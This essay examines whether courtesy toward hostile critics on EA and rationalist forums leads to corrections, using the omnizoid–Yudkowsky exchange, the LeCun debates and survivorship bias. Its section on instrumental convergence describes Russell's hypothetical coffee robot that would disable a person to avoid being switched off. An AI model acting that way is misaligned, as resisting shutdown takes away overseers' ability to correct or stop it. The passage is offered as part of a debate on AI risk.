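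In his reply on the EA Forum, Yudkowsky answered a passing criticism about the brain's energy efficiency, which omnizoid had borrowed from someone else and admitted he didn't understand. On zombies, Yudkowsky said he had never accused philosophers of openly drawing the epiphenomenalist conclusion, but thought they were confused about what their own thought experiment showed. He said that omnizoid had broken "basic rules of epistemic conduct" by opening with personal attacks before supporting them, so he would not answer the rest in detail. He wondered whether the post's upvotes reflected fake accounts "or alternatively a downfall of EA".

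The critic stayed in this case too. He said he appreciated the reply, then quoted the sentence about the "standard term" and repeated that it was false. He seems to be right about that sentence, whatever the merits of Yudkowsky's larger argument. But neither man conceded anything, and Yudkowsky gave no detailed answer on decision theory or animals. Contrary to what the claim predicts, Yudkowsky's sharp reply did not drive the critic away. Instead, the critic's scorn deprived readers of a detailed answer.

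A different reply went better. In the comments on *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong*, someone with a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness began by appreciating the spirit of the post and agreeing that Yudkowsky was far too confident. The commenter then defended him on several points:

- The mistake about zombies was real but subtle, and undergraduates make far worse ones.
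- Denying that animals are conscious is an extreme minority view, but serious experts have held it.
- A respected philosopher had been willing to consider Yudkowsky's decision theory paper for publication after revisions, and a leading journal had accepted a related paper by his co-author.

omnizoid called this a really good comment and admitted to exaggerating when he wrote that no undergraduate would make the zombie mistake. He also accepted the point about the leading journal, while noting that another referee had rejected Yudkowsky's paper. The philosopher changed position too. After another user supplied quotations from Daniel Dennett, the philosopher became less sure that Dennett had denied animal consciousness.

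The two replies make an unusually good comparison because they concern the same post and the same critic. The comparison favours courtesy, but the replies differed in more than tone. The philosopher was a neutral expert who agreed with much of the criticism, and it is easier to concede a point to such a person than to someone you have just attacked. omnizoid was also already familiar with the movement. He had read Yudkowsky's work devotedly and was writing on the movement's own forum for people who shared many of his views.

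### Whether attacks must come last

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Epistemic Conduct for Author Criticism* (2023), Davis thought omnizoid's post was bad but rejected the rule Yudkowsky accused it of breaking, that a writer must refute an argument before criticising its author. Davis agreed that this order is good writing advice, because it keeps a useful conversation from turning into name-calling. But sometimes the author's reliability is the subject. People who write that gummed stamps are better than self-adhesive ones usually state their conclusion before their arguments, and Davis didn't see why the laws of good reasoning should require the opposite order when the conclusion is about a person. He also found that Yudkowsky himself had begun a 2007 post, "Beware of Stephen J. Gould", by attacking Gould's trustworthiness.

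One commenter answered that more people read the beginning of a post than the end, so if the attacks come first, some readers will see them without the evidence and still think less of the target. Another suggested that an author who opens with the attack may have settled on it before examining the arguments. A third replied that a conclusion at the top helps readers decide whether to continue, and a fourth pointed out that a clear thesis is easier to criticise.

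Davis is right that the order of a critique can't make its claims true or false, but it can affect whether the target answers. Yudkowsky cited the order as his reason for stopping. A critic who mainly wants a correction should probably put the evidence first. For a critic who wants to warn other people, as omnizoid did, the target's reply matters less and the warning may belong at the top.

When a commenter accused omnizoid of "bad faith attacks", Davis asked what hidden motive omnizoid was supposed to have, since his post openly gave his irritation and Yudkowsky's influence as reasons for writing it. Even after a good deal of abuse, omnizoid joined the thread to clarify what he had meant, denying a related charge that he had called Yudkowsky a liar and a fraud.

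The year before, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, had published a milder critique of Yudkowsky, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which questioned his forecasting record. After the discussion, Garfinkel posted a list of changes he would make, such as either dropping his overall claim about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky or defending it more explicitly. Civility is supposed to encourage this sort of self-correction, but Garfinkel was measured from the start, so his case can't show how courtesy affects a hostile critic.

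### LeCun and the coffee robot

LeCun is a real outsider. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that intelligent machines would have no drive to dominate people. Other researchers challenged them on Facebook, and the LessWrong post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the discussion. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to stay switched on and gain power, because both would help it achieve the goal.

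Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who takes the danger seriously, imagined a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. A person might switch it off, and it has a button that would disable the person first. If there is a 1% chance of being switched off and pressing the button has no downside, pressing it raises the chance of coffee from 99% to 100%. Zador objected that people would retaliate against a robot that attacked them. If retaliation would stop the coffee more than 1% of the time, the robot does better not to press the button. Both arguments are right, but Russell's assumes a robot that faces no retaliation and Zador's assumes one that does. Russell pointed out that he had been discussing the problem as he defined it, but he did so with a sarcastic remark about whether two and two make four. LeCun wrote that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build such a powerful machine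 without safeguards, and complained that Russell had called him stupid in a magazine.

Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun, then set out each side's arguments. He suggested that their actual disagreement was about whether people could reliably correct a machine's badly chosen goals. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. Zador agreed with much of this summary. LeCun later listed several points on which he and Russell might agree, including that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a powerful system with bad goals that nobody could change.

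That is a usable statement of a crux, and Bengio's summary probably helped to produce it. But LeCun addressed the list to Russell, shortly after Russell had argued that Facebook's own history of choosing the wrong goals for its software "makes my point for me". Russell's sharp argument may have drawn out the concession as much as Bengio's courteous summary did. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun* concludes that people did not significantly change their minds. The participants were also eminent colleagues, so LeCun had reasons to keep talking that a stranger would lack, and they were debating on a site where LessWrong's norms did not apply.

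By 2023 the argument had become harsher. Yudkowsky told LeCun on Twitter that LeCun, as a leading employee of Facebook, had contributed to many cases of teenage depression. Mowshowitz called LeCun's position "Obvious Nonsense", accused him of bad faith, and promised to stop covering him unless his views changed substantially or his actions became far more important.

Charity still led to a better question under that post, though LeCun took no part in the discussion. One commenter doubted that LeCun had ever said AI posed "zero threat", and thought he was saying something closer to "we will see the danger in time and stop". Mowshowitz believed he had seen LeCun make the stronger claim elsewhere, but he edited the line. The commenter went on to suggest that the most important technical question was how much warning people would get.

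### Critics who are missing from the record

The case of Émile Torres, whom the EA Forum's moderators banned in 2021, shows the limits of courtesy more clearly. Torres now writes elsewhere and alleges threats and harassment by effective altruists. A comment thread can't establish whether those allegations are true, and a polite reply would not adequately answer them. Someone who believes them has little reason to accept the Forum's request to presume good faith.

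The ban also shows a tension in the argument for civility. The claim about hostile critics gives other users a reason to reply courteously, but the civility rules apply to the critics too, so a strict forum may remove scornful outsiders before anyone has tried a patient reply. LessWrong's screening of newcomers can have the same effect.

The critics whose exchanges are public are an unusual group, because they chose to post, got past the moderators and stayed long enough to have an argument. Others read a few threads and decided not to post, or left after one unpleasant answer.

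This can make it hard to tell even whether politeness helps or hurts. Suppose 100 scornful critics come to a forum where people answer rudely, and another 100 to one where people answer politely. On the rude forum only the five most determined critics stay, and four of them say something useful. On the polite forum 20 stay, and 12 say something useful. Someone who read only the surviving discussions would conclude that rudeness works better, because 80% of the remaining critics were useful on the rude forum and only 60% on the polite one, even though the polite forum got useful criticism from three times as many critics.

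The error can also make courtesy look more effective than it is. People remember and link to arguments that ended well, and a long, careful critique such as titotal's gets far more attention than twenty polite replies that nobody answered.

### Whether people correct clear errors anyway

Courtesy may matter less than it seems if people correct specific, checkable errors regardless of tone. The criticisms above give this explanation some support.

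| Criticism | How the critic put it | Could readers check it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| titotal: the publicised graph didn't represent the model | Harshly | Yes | The authors agreed |
| titotal: one argument for the curve pointed the other way | Harshly | Yes | The authors dropped it |
| titotal: the curve itself was unjustified | Harshly | Only in part | The authors disagreed |
| Chalmers: the zombie argument doesn't require epiphenomenalism | Politely | Yes | The sentence was still there for omnizoid to quote in 2023 |
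| omnizoid: the same point | Scornfully | Yes | Yudkowsky defended his argument |
| The philosopher: omnizoid overstated how basic the mistake was | Politely | Only in part | omnizoid agreed |
| A commenter: LeCun hadn't said "zero threat" | Politely | Yes | Mowshowitz edited the line |

The forecasters accepted titotal's points when anyone could confirm them by reading the code or following the reasoning, and resisted when he challenged their judgement. His tone was much the same throughout, so it can't explain the difference. But neither checkability nor tone easily explains the zombie case, in which a leading expert politely raised a checkable point, a scornful student raised it again years later, and the sentence wasn't changed either time.

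The person receiving the criticism probably matters more than this explanation suggests. Lifland and Kokotajlo had promised to pay for errors before they knew who would find them or how rude that person would be. Yudkowsky was defending a position he had held for many years against someone who had just publicly told people not to trust him. Promising in advance to pay for errors gives authors a reason to look for the useful part of a hostile post, even when they don't feel charitable towards the critic.

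Courtesy probably matters most when a critic hasn't yet said anything that people can check. titotal's article already contained the calculations, so the authors could have used them without speaking to him. The user who complained about misleading marketing had given much less detail, and Lifland learned what the complaint was because he asked.
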